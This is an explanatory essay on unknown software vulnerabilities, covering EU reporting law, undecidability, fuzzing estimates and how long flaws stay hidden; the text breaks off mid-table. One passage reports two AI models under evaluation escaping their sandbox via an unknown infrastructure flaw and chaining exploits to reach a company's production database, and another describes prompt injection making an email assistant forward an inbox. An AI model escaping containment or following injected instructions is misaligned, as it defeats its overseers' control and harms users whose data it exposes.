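# Unknown Software Vulnerabilities and the Limits of Preventive Governance

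## What are unknown vulnerabilities, and how does governance try to prevent them?

An unknown vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that the people responsible for fixing it do not know about. An attacker may know about it, or it may be undiscovered. Preventive governance consists of the laws, standards, policies, reviews and tests meant to keep vulnerabilities out of a system, or remove them, before anyone is harmed. It works best against mistakes that someone can describe in advance, because an inspector cannot check a product for a particular flaw that nobody has found yet.

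Unknown vulnerabilities are about as old as software, but the economics of finding them have changed. *After Cheap Discovery*, by the independent researcher Sistany (2026), builds on Adam Chlipala's argument that most software never had much technical protection. Few experts could find flaws, and they spent their time on the targets that paid, so other software was protected mainly by not being worth the effort. Automated tools, including AI models, are taking that protection away.

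### What counts as a vulnerability

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The causes it lists include programming errors, configuration choices, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment.

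A security policy is the set of rules for who may do what with a system and its data. Some of these rules may be written down, while others are left implicit because everyone would agree on them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of key-management software that leaks secret keys. The program's purpose makes the leak a vulnerability, even if no document forbids it.

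Other cases have no such consensus. Spring's example is a DNS server, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. An operator can run one as an open resolver, which answers queries from anyone on the internet, or as a local resolver, which should answer only the operator's own network. Two servers with the same software and settings could both answer a stranger's query, and this would be a vulnerability only on the one meant to be local. The difference lies in what each owner meant to allow, not in the code.

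Inspecting a program is not enough to find all its vulnerabilities, because the examiner also needs to know the security policy it is meant to meet. Policies differ between organisations and change over time, so a system can become vulnerable without any change to its code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, reports a similar difficulty in practice. Vendors have more trouble detecting logic and design flaws in business appliances, because the software is behaving as its designers intended.

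An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its policy forbids. CERT/CC also separates a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. A version of an operating system may have a flaw, while a server running that version is safe because the flaw can be exploited only in a configuration the server does not use. The vendor repairs the product, and each operator then has to repair its own instances on a separate schedule.

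### Unknown to whom?

A flaw can be a secret from some people and familiar to others, and it makes a large practical difference which.

Sometimes nobody knows that a vulnerability exists, but this is hard to establish even afterwards. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) point out in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that a lack of evidence that anyone exploited a flaw does not show that nobody did.

Sometimes only attackers know about a vulnerability. In 2025, extortionists broke into companies that run Oracle E-Business Suite, a business software package, by exploiting CVE-2025-61882, CVE-2025-61884, or both. Charrier and colleagues date the start of exploitation to 9 August at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a patch, with suspicious activity going back to 10 July. In late September, executives received emails alleging the theft of their data.

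A third possibility is that the vendor knows about the flaw and has told no one. Sistany uses the term "residue" for vulnerabilities that a company has confirmed, assessed and decided to ship with. Customers bear the risk without knowing about the decision. A vendor's list of these flaws is also worth stealing, because its staff have already located and rated them.

The law leaves this third case largely unregulated. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the Union, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The text on EUR-Lex defines these as vulnerabilities for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a legal commentary, explains that an unpatched flaw with no sign of malicious use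 does not by itself trigger a mandatory report. A vendor can therefore find a flaw, rate its severity and defer the fix without having to report it under the Act, unless someone exploits it.

Finally, a vulnerability may be disclosed to everyone, and it then usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), CVEs let different parties discuss a flaw and be sure they mean the same one. The two Oracle labels are CVE identifiers. The catalogue doesn't include every vulnerability that someone has found. CERT/CC observes that operators often correct a misconfigured router or cloud service on the spot and publish nothing.

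Strictly speaking, only the first two cases are unknown vulnerabilities, because in the other two the vendor can act. But a customer deciding whether to buy cannot see either a flaw on the vendor's private list or one that nobody has found.

### Four kinds of measure

Governance starts with prevention. Designers work out on paper how an attacker might proceed, programmers follow rules for secure code, and testers attack the product before customers get it. All of these measures depend on someone recognising a mistake, or at least a familiar type of mistake.

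Two other kinds of measures do not require that knowledge. Exposure reduction limits which parts of a system an attacker can reach, and what the attacker could reach from there. For example, an operator can take a server off the public internet, switch off unused features, or give each account access only to the files it needs. Monitoring means recording what happens on running systems and watching for signs of intrusion. Spring notes that signs of compromise suggest a machine has a vulnerability but do not identify which one. Monitoring can detect an attacker only after they do something visible, while exposure reduction can be in place years earlier.

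Incident response starts when somebody notices an intrusion. Staff shut the intruder out, repair the damage and work out how the intruder got in. CERT/CC distinguishes this from vulnerability response, which handles reports of flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. The two overlap when an intrusion reveals a flaw.

Once people know of a specific flaw, they can remediate or mitigate it. Spring defines remediation as removing the vulnerability, for example by applying a patch or retiring the system, and mitigation as reducing its impact without removing it, for example by restricting network access to the vulnerable part. Closing a network port counts as mitigation if it is done because of a particular flaw, but if it is done because nobody needs the port open, it reduces exposure to flaws in general. Sistany argues that vendors should not count mitigated flaws as fixed,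 because mitigating a flaw means deciding to ship with it present.

A legislature can require any of the four. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include secure default settings and regular security tests, but also limited attack surfaces, records of relevant internal activity, techniques that reduce the impact of an incident, and security updates without delay. Apart from the reporting duties, most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

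### The life of one flaw

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy build on an older framework that names nine dates in the life of a vulnerability, from its introduction to the installation of a fix. They add the date on which someone observed the vulnerability in use.

Suppose a vendor sells a server program that stores documents for law firms and hospitals. On 2 March 2026 a programmer adds a function that opens attached images without checking their size. Testers miss the flaw, and the new version ships on 4 May. On 10 June 2027 a criminal group finds the flaw, and on 1 July the group uses it to enter a law firm's network. The firm's staff notice large transfers at night, trace them to the server and tell the vendor on 20 August. The vendor discloses the flaw on 2 September, with advice to take the server off the internet, and releases a patch on 13 September. A hospital that runs the same program installs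 the patch on 20 October.

| Dates | Who knows | Period | What can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March to 4 May 2026 | Nobody | Zero-day | Prevention: review and testing before release |
| 4 May 2026 to 10 June 2027 | Nobody | Zero-day | Prevention, if the vendor keeps testing; exposure reduction by customers |
| 10 June to 20 August 2027 | The criminals | Zero-day | Exposure reduction; monitoring, once there is an intruder to notice |
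| 20 August to 2 September 2027 | The criminals, the law firm, the vendor | Zero-day | Incident response at the law firm; the vendor's work on a patch |
| 2 to 13 September 2027 | Everyone | Zero-day, already public | Mitigation by all customers; monitoring for this particular attack |
| 13 September to 20 October 2027 | Everyone | N-day | Remediation: the hospital can install the patch |

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public patch, and a zero-day attack exploits it before a patch is public. By this definition, the invented flaw is a zero-day from the moment the programmer writes it, and zero-day attacks are possible in practice for the 74 days from 1 July to 13 September. Usage varies. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch became public, which would exclude every flaw that the vendor patched before anyone exploited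 it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists "zero day" first among the terms it aims to clarify.

An n-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that still works against systems whose operators have not patched them. From 2 to 13 September, the flaw is both a zero-day and an n-day, because it is public and has no patch. For practical purposes, it becomes an n-day on 13 September, because until then customers can remove it only by giving up the program.

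The n-day period can be the more dangerous one for an ordinary organisation. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense? (2026)* cites earlier research in which disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch each made attacks more frequent in the short run. The group that found the flaw may have had no interest in the hospital, but after 2 September anyone who reads security advisories could try to use the flaw against it.

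The older framework defines an organisation's time of exposure as the interval between the release of a fix and its installation, which for the hospital is 37 days. However, the criminals could have attacked it on any of the 111 days since 1 July, and faster patching would not have shortened the first 74 because no fix had been released. The official measure is therefore a fair test of how quickly the hospital patches, but a poor guide to how much danger it was in.

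The reporting law could not do so either, because its deadlines run from when the vendor becomes aware of the exploitation. If the product is on the EU market, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the example, the deadlines start running on 20 August, when the intruder has already been inside the law firm for fifty days.

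The full timeline of a real flaw is rarely known. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 catalogued vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a disclosure date for 98% of them, but evidence of when a patch appeared for only 15.7%. None had a published date for when the flaw was reported to the vendor. Version numbers do not show when a programmer introduced a flaw, and each customer's installation date is private. Most of the exploitation dates are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, so the first attack may have come much earlier.

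### Where flaws can sit in an AI system

An AI system includes ordinary software that serves the model to users, stores their data and isolates the model from other machines. This software has the same kinds of flaws as any other code. Sistany recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two models under internal evaluation left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the conventional infrastructure that handled permitted outgoing traffic, and chained further vulnerabilities until they reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

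The trained model, by contrast, is a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its behaviour comes from those numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its characteristic weakness is the jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its developer's policy forbids. The DNS example applies here too. A working exploit for an old flaw may be a legitimate answer in a service for security researchers but a violation in a public chatbot, even if the same model produces both.

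Flaws can also arise from the tools and data connected to the model. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send replies. A stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, and the assistant follows it. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. The mail program may work as intended, and the model may only be following instructions, as its makers trained it to do. The vulnerability comes from combining the two, which fits CERT/CC's phrase about unexpected interactions between systems.

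For some purposes, EU law treats a product that is also a high-risk AI system as a single product. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection.

### What prevention cannot promise

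One of those essential requirements is that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Because the rule covers only known vulnerabilities, a manufacturer can comply in full and still sell a product with a serious flaw that nobody has found. It is hard to see how the legislators could have asked for more, since a manufacturer cannot show that a product is free of flaws it cannot identify. CERT/CC considers it unlikely that early practices such as secure coding will ever eliminate all vulnerabilities, and Spring argues from the theory of computation that there are always more to find.

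Prevention may make a system's vulnerabilities fewer and harder to exploit, but even after the makers have finished every review and test they planned, it cannot guarantee that no flaw remains through which an intruder could violate the system's security policy. Other measures then have to limit what an intruder can reach through an unknown flaw, reveal the intrusion while it is under way, and get the flaw fixed on every affected machine once somebody has identified it. How far they can do so determines the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after people have applied all the planned tests and safeguards.

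## Can proof or testing show that no vulnerabilities remain?

A proof can rule out whole classes of vulnerability in a small component, if someone has specified exactly what it should do. For a large program, no known method can show that no vulnerabilities remain, and testing can at best estimate how hard the next one would be to find with the same tools. Spring makes the stronger claim that there are always more to find. He bases it on a theorem about questions that no computer can answer, but the theorem supports only part of the claim.

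### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten will stop, but it can be very hard to tell whether a longer program will. Alan Turing proved that no method can take any program and any input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. His proof concerns an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which reads, writes and erases marks on an endless paper tape. This simple machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

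The proof assumes that such a method exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker, H. Given a program and an input, H outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", and it is never wrong.
2. Use H to build a second program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
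4. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H was wrong again.

A better checker would not help, because anyone could build a new D from it. Running a program answers the question only if the program stops. One that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no method gives the right answer for every program. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check.

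A security example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a policy forbids printing a secret key, and a tool can determine, for any program, whether it will ever do so. Take any program m and input n, and write a new program that first runs m on n and then prints the key. The new program breaks the policy only if m halts on n. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such tool can exist.

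### From halting to vulnerabilities

Spring's own argument is similar. He imagines a function v that takes a program m, an input n and a number i, which labels one of the states the program passes through. The function returns 1 if that state is secure and 2 if it is not. Defining v properly requires knowing how far the labels go. They end at some largest number K if the program halts and go on forever if it doesn't. Anyone who could compute v for all programs could therefore tell which programs halt. Nobody can do that, so nobody can compute v.

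This argument has a gap, because a program with a finite number of states can still run forever by repeating the same three. The conclusion is still right, and the secret key example shows this without relying on the labels.

A more practical objection is that real computers have finite memory, while Turing's proof requires an endless tape. With a finite number of states, a checker could in principle follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. One of Spring's two answers is that a network connection or a person at a keyboard acts as an endless tape. This is true only if the program can also store data elsewhere and read it back, because a device with fixed memory has a finite number of states no matter how much input it receives.

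Spring gives a better answer by counting the states a program can be in. Suppose a program on an ordinary smartphone can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory. Each of the 3.5 billion bytes can take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power of 3.5 billion possible states, or about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion. Cryptographers regard about 10 to the power of 77 possibilities as safe from exhaustive search. Spring then supposes that a very successful analysis has reduced every kilobyte to one true-or-false statement. That leaves about 3.4 million statements, which can still be combined in about 10 to the power of 1,028,912 ways.

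### What follows from undecidability

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a single procedure that works for all programs. They do not show that every program has a flaw, and someone may still be able to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that ignores its input, prints "hello" and stops does not leak any keys, and a reader can see this in a few seconds. Spring accepts that a function like v can exist for a specific program and input, though he says that defining one amounts to declaring a security policy. He also cites an analysis of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods (blocks of code within a program) had at least one property that an algorithm could decide.

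Spring also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as though it meant "uncountable". A set is countable if its members can be listed so that each one eventually appears. A question is undecidable if no program answers every case of it correctly. The set of all programs is countable, as Spring himself notes, so the set of programs that halt is countable too, but whether a given program halts is undecidable.

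The confusion affects his argument, because he suggests that a countable set of vulnerabilities might be acceptable, since a program could list them. Such a program is possible for any policy whose violations a machine can recognise. It would run the software on every possible input, for longer and longer, and record each violation. Every such flaw would eventually appear on the list, but in general nobody could tell when the list was complete.

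The theorem shows that no tool can be right about the vulnerabilities of every program. Any tool must miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or leave some programs undecided. Programs of ordinary size also have too many states to check one at a time. The stronger claim that useful software can't be free of vulnerabilities doesn't follow from the theorem. It may well be true of most products on the market, but that is a judgement about how people build software.

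Where to spend money on security depends on how many vulnerabilities remain. If there are few, it makes sense to find and remove them. The security writer Dan Geer, whom Spring quotes, thinks they are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market. Spring thinks the supply is effectively unlimited and would rather invest in fast patching and resilient design, which keeps a system's service acceptable when part of it fails. He wants defenders to segment their networks on the assumption that some machines contain unknown flaws. He also wants good engineering to continue, because it reduces the number of vulnerabilities.

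A hospital that buys a server program has no way to show that the program is flawless. That is reason enough to follow this advice, even if some programs have no flaws.

### Proofs about particular programs

Formal verification is the best answer to Spring's pessimism. An engineer writes in logic what a program must do, then proves, usually with software, that it does so for every possible input. The proof does not have to check the program's states one by one, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair. Spring gives the example of a loop that works on one kilobyte of memory, which can be in any of 2^8192 states. A single statement of a couple of dozen characters, which remains true on each pass through the loop, can cover them all. The number of states is therefore a much weaker argument against proof than against exhaustive checking.

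Microsoft has used verification in the Windows Virtual Switch, which carries network traffic to and from virtual machines. Its engineers proved that the switch's parsers, which read incoming data and work out where each field begins and ends, follow a formal description of that data. Attackers often target parsers with malformed data. Spring reports that the work eliminated many classes of implementation vulnerability in that component.

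Like any proof about code, this one depends on assumptions. The formal description must match what the engineers meant, and the proof software, compiler and processor must behave as assumed. The proof does not cover the rest of the switch or the design of the network protocols. Spring gives the example of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. A parser can read TCP messages exactly as the specification requires even if the specification is ambiguous or flawed.

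Attackers can exploit what a proof leaves out. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) mentions a theft of $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the protocol was cryptographically sound, but the thief used a flaw in its implementation. Böhme also notes that a specification may cover some kinds of error but not others. It might let a verifier check for race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, but not for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

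Another approach is to restrict what a program has to read. A group of researchers known as LangSec, short for language-theoretic security, wants programs to accept only inputs in simple, well-defined formats. Their preferred class is the deterministic context-free languages, which a program can read from left to right while keeping track of nested brackets, without ever having to guess. PDF and HTML are too complicated to qualify. The less a language can express, the more a programmer can prove about the code that handles it. (Spring describes these languages as less expressive than finite state machines, but he has the order backwards.)

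Spring infers that we should expect undiscovered parsing flaws in any format where a length field affects how a program reads the rest, which by his account includes nearly every modern network protocol. The inference is too strong. The parsers in Microsoft's switch read network data, and they are a counterexample. A complicated format makes proofs harder and rules out some general methods, but someone can still prove that a particular parser handles it correctly.

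The largest success Spring reports comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Researchers on one of its projects wrote components of aviation software in small special-purpose languages, each less powerful than a Turing machine. Their work contributed to a working prototype of a Boeing helicopter, and Spring considers the gain in security substantial. But few developers have adopted the LangSec tools, and he thinks the economics of software may explain why. Vendors have reasons to rush to market, and their customers pay for the incidents that follow. Proving things about a program is also much easier when its developers write the proof alongside the code, so proof is little help with the software that hospitals and law firms already run.

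### Testing as a survey of species

For most software, then, the evidence of security comes from testing. The most widely used automated method is fuzzing, which runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and records which ones make it crash. AFL, a popular fuzzer, starts from sample files and changes them at random. When a changed file makes the program do something new, AFL keeps it and changes it further. Developers can also add sanitizers, checks that deliberately crash the program when it misuses memory, so that these errors don't go unnoticed.

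A week of testing without a crash proves very little about whether vulnerabilities remain, which makes it hard for certifiers to decide how much testing to require. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a security company selling a fuzzer that was part of a certification process for medical devices. The scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or what risk of a remaining vulnerability was acceptable, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

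To do better, Böhme proposes borrowing a method from ecology. Biologists who survey insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can use their catch to estimate how much they have missed. In one survey, 102 researchers put in 66 person-years of work and collected 129,494 arthropods of 6,144 species from less than half a hectare. In a fuzzing campaign, each input is like an insect, and the program behaviour it triggers is its species. A behaviour might be the path the input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes.

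The simplest estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, is the number of behaviours the fuzzer has triggered exactly once, divided by the number of inputs it has tried. This approximates the probability that the next input will trigger a new behaviour. The reasoning is that behaviours seen once are the best evidence about those not yet seen. Similarly, if a forest survey has found many species only once, the forest probably holds many more, but if every species has turned up hundreds of times, the survey is probably close to complete.

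Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs without a crash, and 5 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is then 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. Most new behaviours are harmless, so this is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, provided that the fuzzer would detect it.

The estimate sounds small, but it applies to each input, and Böhme notes that a fuzzer can try a million inputs in a few minutes. Continuing this campaign would probably reveal another new behaviour before long. If no behaviour had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that would not prove that nothing was left.

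Böhme also ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The table shows the campaign at two points. A path is a route through the code.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
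| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 78% | 98% |

After a week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and the program had not crashed. Without the estimates, a tester would have had little basis for judging how many paths remained. The time since AFL last found a new path was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though AFL was finding new paths much more slowly by then.

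### Where the estimate stops

All of these figures describe what AFL can reach, but how easily a flaw is found depends on the search method, and an attacker may use a different one. Suppose a program opens an administrator's menu to anyone who sends a certain 16-byte password, which a programmer left in the code by mistake. A fuzzer that sends random bytes has about a 1 in 10^38 chance of guessing the password on each try. It could run for centuries while the estimate kept falling, even though an attacker who read the code could find the password in an afternoon.

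Böhme states that the estimate applies only to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. It leaves out flaws that the fuzzer cannot trigger, such as a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low, if the fuzzer can't simulate that condition. It also leaves out flaws that the fuzzer triggers but does not recognise. For example, an input may give an ordinary user an administrator's powers without crashing the program, and the fuzzer will count this as harmless behaviour.

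Spring objects to statistics of this kind. He asks what we should believe about the remaining vulnerabilities if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. Spring thinks this method fails for software because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the two catches must be statistically independent, which he says program outputs are not.

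His point about identity raises a serious problem for anyone counting vulnerabilities. Böhme's estimate avoids part of it by counting paths, which a machine can tell apart exactly, but it therefore measures unexplored behaviour rather than flaws.

The assumption of independence holds for a blackbox fuzzer, which draws every input in the same way regardless of earlier results. It doesn't hold for AFL, a greybox fuzzer that uses earlier results to select new inputs, because some undiscovered behaviours become more likely as the campaign goes on. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate in tests on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing with AFL.

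A later study, cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in greybox fuzzing and proposed a more realistic method. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes extensions of Böhme's framework that estimate the risk of stopping too early and the maximum number of paths a fuzzer could reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines how reliable estimates of that maximum are, which is still an open question. Because of the halting problem, no general method can determine from the code alone which parts of a program can run, so researchers need such estimates.

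A certifier could still use these numbers. Requiring a fuzzing campaign to reach a stated estimate, with a named fuzzer and named sanitizers, would be better than letting testers decide from experience when to stop. The certificate would have to state those conditions, or a buyer might take it as a promise that covers every attacker.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

If testing can't show that no vulnerabilities remain, a vendor might still hope to get close to certainty by using more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much the extra machines would help. They collected data from campaigns on nearly three hundred open-source programs, using AFL and LibFuzzer, Google's greybox fuzzer, for a total of more than four years of processor time. They simulated larger fleets by rescaling time, so that a flaw found after eight minutes on one machine counted as found after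 one minute on eight machines.

Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find a given set of known vulnerabilities. With 512 machines, that time fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But each doubling added only about the same number of new vulnerabilities, or fewer, so the number of machines needed to find each additional one grew exponentially.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an invented case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find about five more in a month.

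Böhme and Falk argue that the law holds because a few flaws are easy to hit and a great many are extremely rare. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before, finding the next takes about twice as many inputs. The law would not hold if only one flaw were left or if all flaws were equally likely, but the curves from their experiments closely match the ones they simulated by assuming that some flaws are much rarer than others.

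The study leaves out the work of coordinating many machines, so real costs would be higher. The pattern is also not perfectly smooth. In the XML library libxml2, code coverage rose suddenly after a slow period, and extending the run to three months revealed two separate phases of growth. A campaign that seems to have stopped making progress may not yet have reached the next part of the program.

This is partly good news for defenders. A vendor that has fuzzed its product thoroughly has made further vulnerabilities very expensive to find with the same fuzzer, and Böhme and Falk note that in a program nobody has fuzzed before, even a little fuzzing finds most of the vulnerabilities it can find. But the vendor's advantage depends on attackers using the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, several replied that improving the fuzzer helps more than adding machines.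 One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, said that better ways of altering inputs and better feedback could cut the cost by orders of magnitude. A new technique can therefore eliminate a vendor's lead, and AI tools are now a source of such techniques.

Spring doubts that defenders could make searching for vulnerabilities so expensive that attackers give up, perhaps because their computers would earn more by mining bitcoin. If fewer people searched, fewer newly found vulnerabilities would reach the market, and their price would rise until searching became profitable again.

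### A small attacker and a large defender

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with an example. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers, and Brian must find the bugs first to stop him. The computer runs Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has 1 million bugs, each taking an average of 1 billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates and the help of allied governments, which give him the equivalent of 10 million hours a year.

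The expected number of bugs found is the total number of bugs multiplied by the hours of testing and divided by 1 billion. Paddy can expect to find one bug in a year and Brian 10,000. But Brian's 10,000 are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours of testing a year.

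Even after ten years, Brian knows of just under 10% of the bugs. Paddy has found about ten by then, and Brian has probably found only one of those. Brian would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years at his present rate, to have a 50% chance of finding any particular bug.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that they follow the pattern in Böhme and Falk's work, where one bug takes about an hour of testing to find, the next two hours, the next four, and so on without end. Suppose also that Paddy and Brian use the same fuzzer. Anything Paddy finds in 1,000 hours is then likely to be an easy bug that Brian found long ago, and Paddy's chance of finding one that Brian missed in his first year is about 1 in 7,000. If there were a thousand bugs at each level of difficulty, the chance would be roughly 1 in 7.

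So a large defender can get well ahead of a small attacker who searches in the same way. Anderson's more pessimistic view fits better when a program has very many flaws of similar rarity, or when the attacker searches differently, because he may then easily find flaws that the defender's tools almost always miss.

Anderson considers possible ways out of the trap. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy could restore his advantage by recruiting 100 volunteers or trading information with other attackers. One change might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the security bugs were stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Memory-safe programming languages work on the same principle. Such changes help more than finding bugs individually, since Brian doesn't have to know where any of the bugs are.

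The third way is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that people can find all its bugs. Formal verification also works best here, since a proof about a small component is much easier to write than one about an operating system. According to Anderson, engineers had understood the idea of keeping this part small since the early 1970s, but he did not expect vendors to adopt it soon. A strict security core makes work harder for application developers, and operating system vendors need their support.

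## How long do vulnerabilities stay hidden, and is AI changing that?

The best estimate from before current AI tools is that a vulnerability someone finds and keeps secret stays hidden from the public for about seven years on average. People now find flaws much faster, and the number of published CVE records more than doubled in 2026. It is much less clear that attackers have fewer unknown flaws to use, since the number of zero-days defenders catch them using has not fallen.

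### Seven years on average

The seven-year figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The study analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, a kind of collection that outsiders rarely see, to inform the debate over whether governments should keep zero-day flaws for their own operations or report them to vendors. If rival states hold the same flaws, a government that stays silent leaves its own citizens exposed and gains little, but if there is hardly any overlap, reporting a flaw gives up a useful tool without taking one away from a rival.

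The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw predicted how long it would last. Once the researchers had found an exploitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, so an attacker could get years of use from less than a month's work.

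These lifetimes start when the finder discovers the flaw, so they leave out the time it had already spent in the code. The sample is also unusual because it comes from one group of exploit developers, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. Such a group has reason to keep flaws that work reliably in products worth attacking, and its collection could not include flaws that vendors fixed before the group noticed them. The survival estimates use only 127 of the exploits. More than half of the collection was still publicly unknown when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model that projects how much longer those flaws would stay unknown.

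Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. This figure and the average life come from different calculations, so neither can be derived from the other. If discovery and disclosure by outsiders, at a steady 5.7% a year, were the only way for a flaw's secrecy to end, the average life would be about 17 years.

The 5.7% is also a poor guide to whether a rival has the same flaw, because it covers only discoveries that became public. A rival intelligence service that finds the flaw will probably keep it secret for the same reasons as the first finder. If two services held the same flaw for ten years, the data would show no overlap during that time. The chance that at least one outsider has found a flaw must therefore be at least 5.7%, and could be much higher. The chance that one particular rival has found it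 could be higher or lower than 5.7%.

Coordinated disclosure relies on rediscovery being rare. A finder commonly gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details, which protects customers only if nobody hostile finds the flaw in the meantime. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI in vulnerability research, mentions a case from October 2026 in which this failed. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now ask finders to treat any bug they found with a language model as public. One case isn't enough to estimate how often rediscovery happens, but RAND's figure may be out of date because it comes from a time when people and fuzzers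 did the searching.

### Counting the zero-days that attackers use

Another approach is to count the hidden flaws that attackers reveal by using them. In Google's review of 2025, Charrier and colleagues count 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These totals include only detected cases, so the rise from 78 to 90 could mean more attacks or better detection. Older research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so some flaws that attackers were using in 2025 will enter the counts only in later years.

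Google's trends report for 2026 found that zero-day exploitation rose from about 8 cases a month to about 11. Most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days, which defenders could in principle have patched. In May 2026, Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it attributed to AI-assisted development. That case shows that attackers can use AI to develop such exploits, but not how often they do. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

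Other researchers count exploited flaws differently, which affects how to interpret their results. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, uses two catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

| Source | What counts as a zero-day or early attack | Figure |
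|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | Malicious exploitation before a patch was public | 90 in 2025 |
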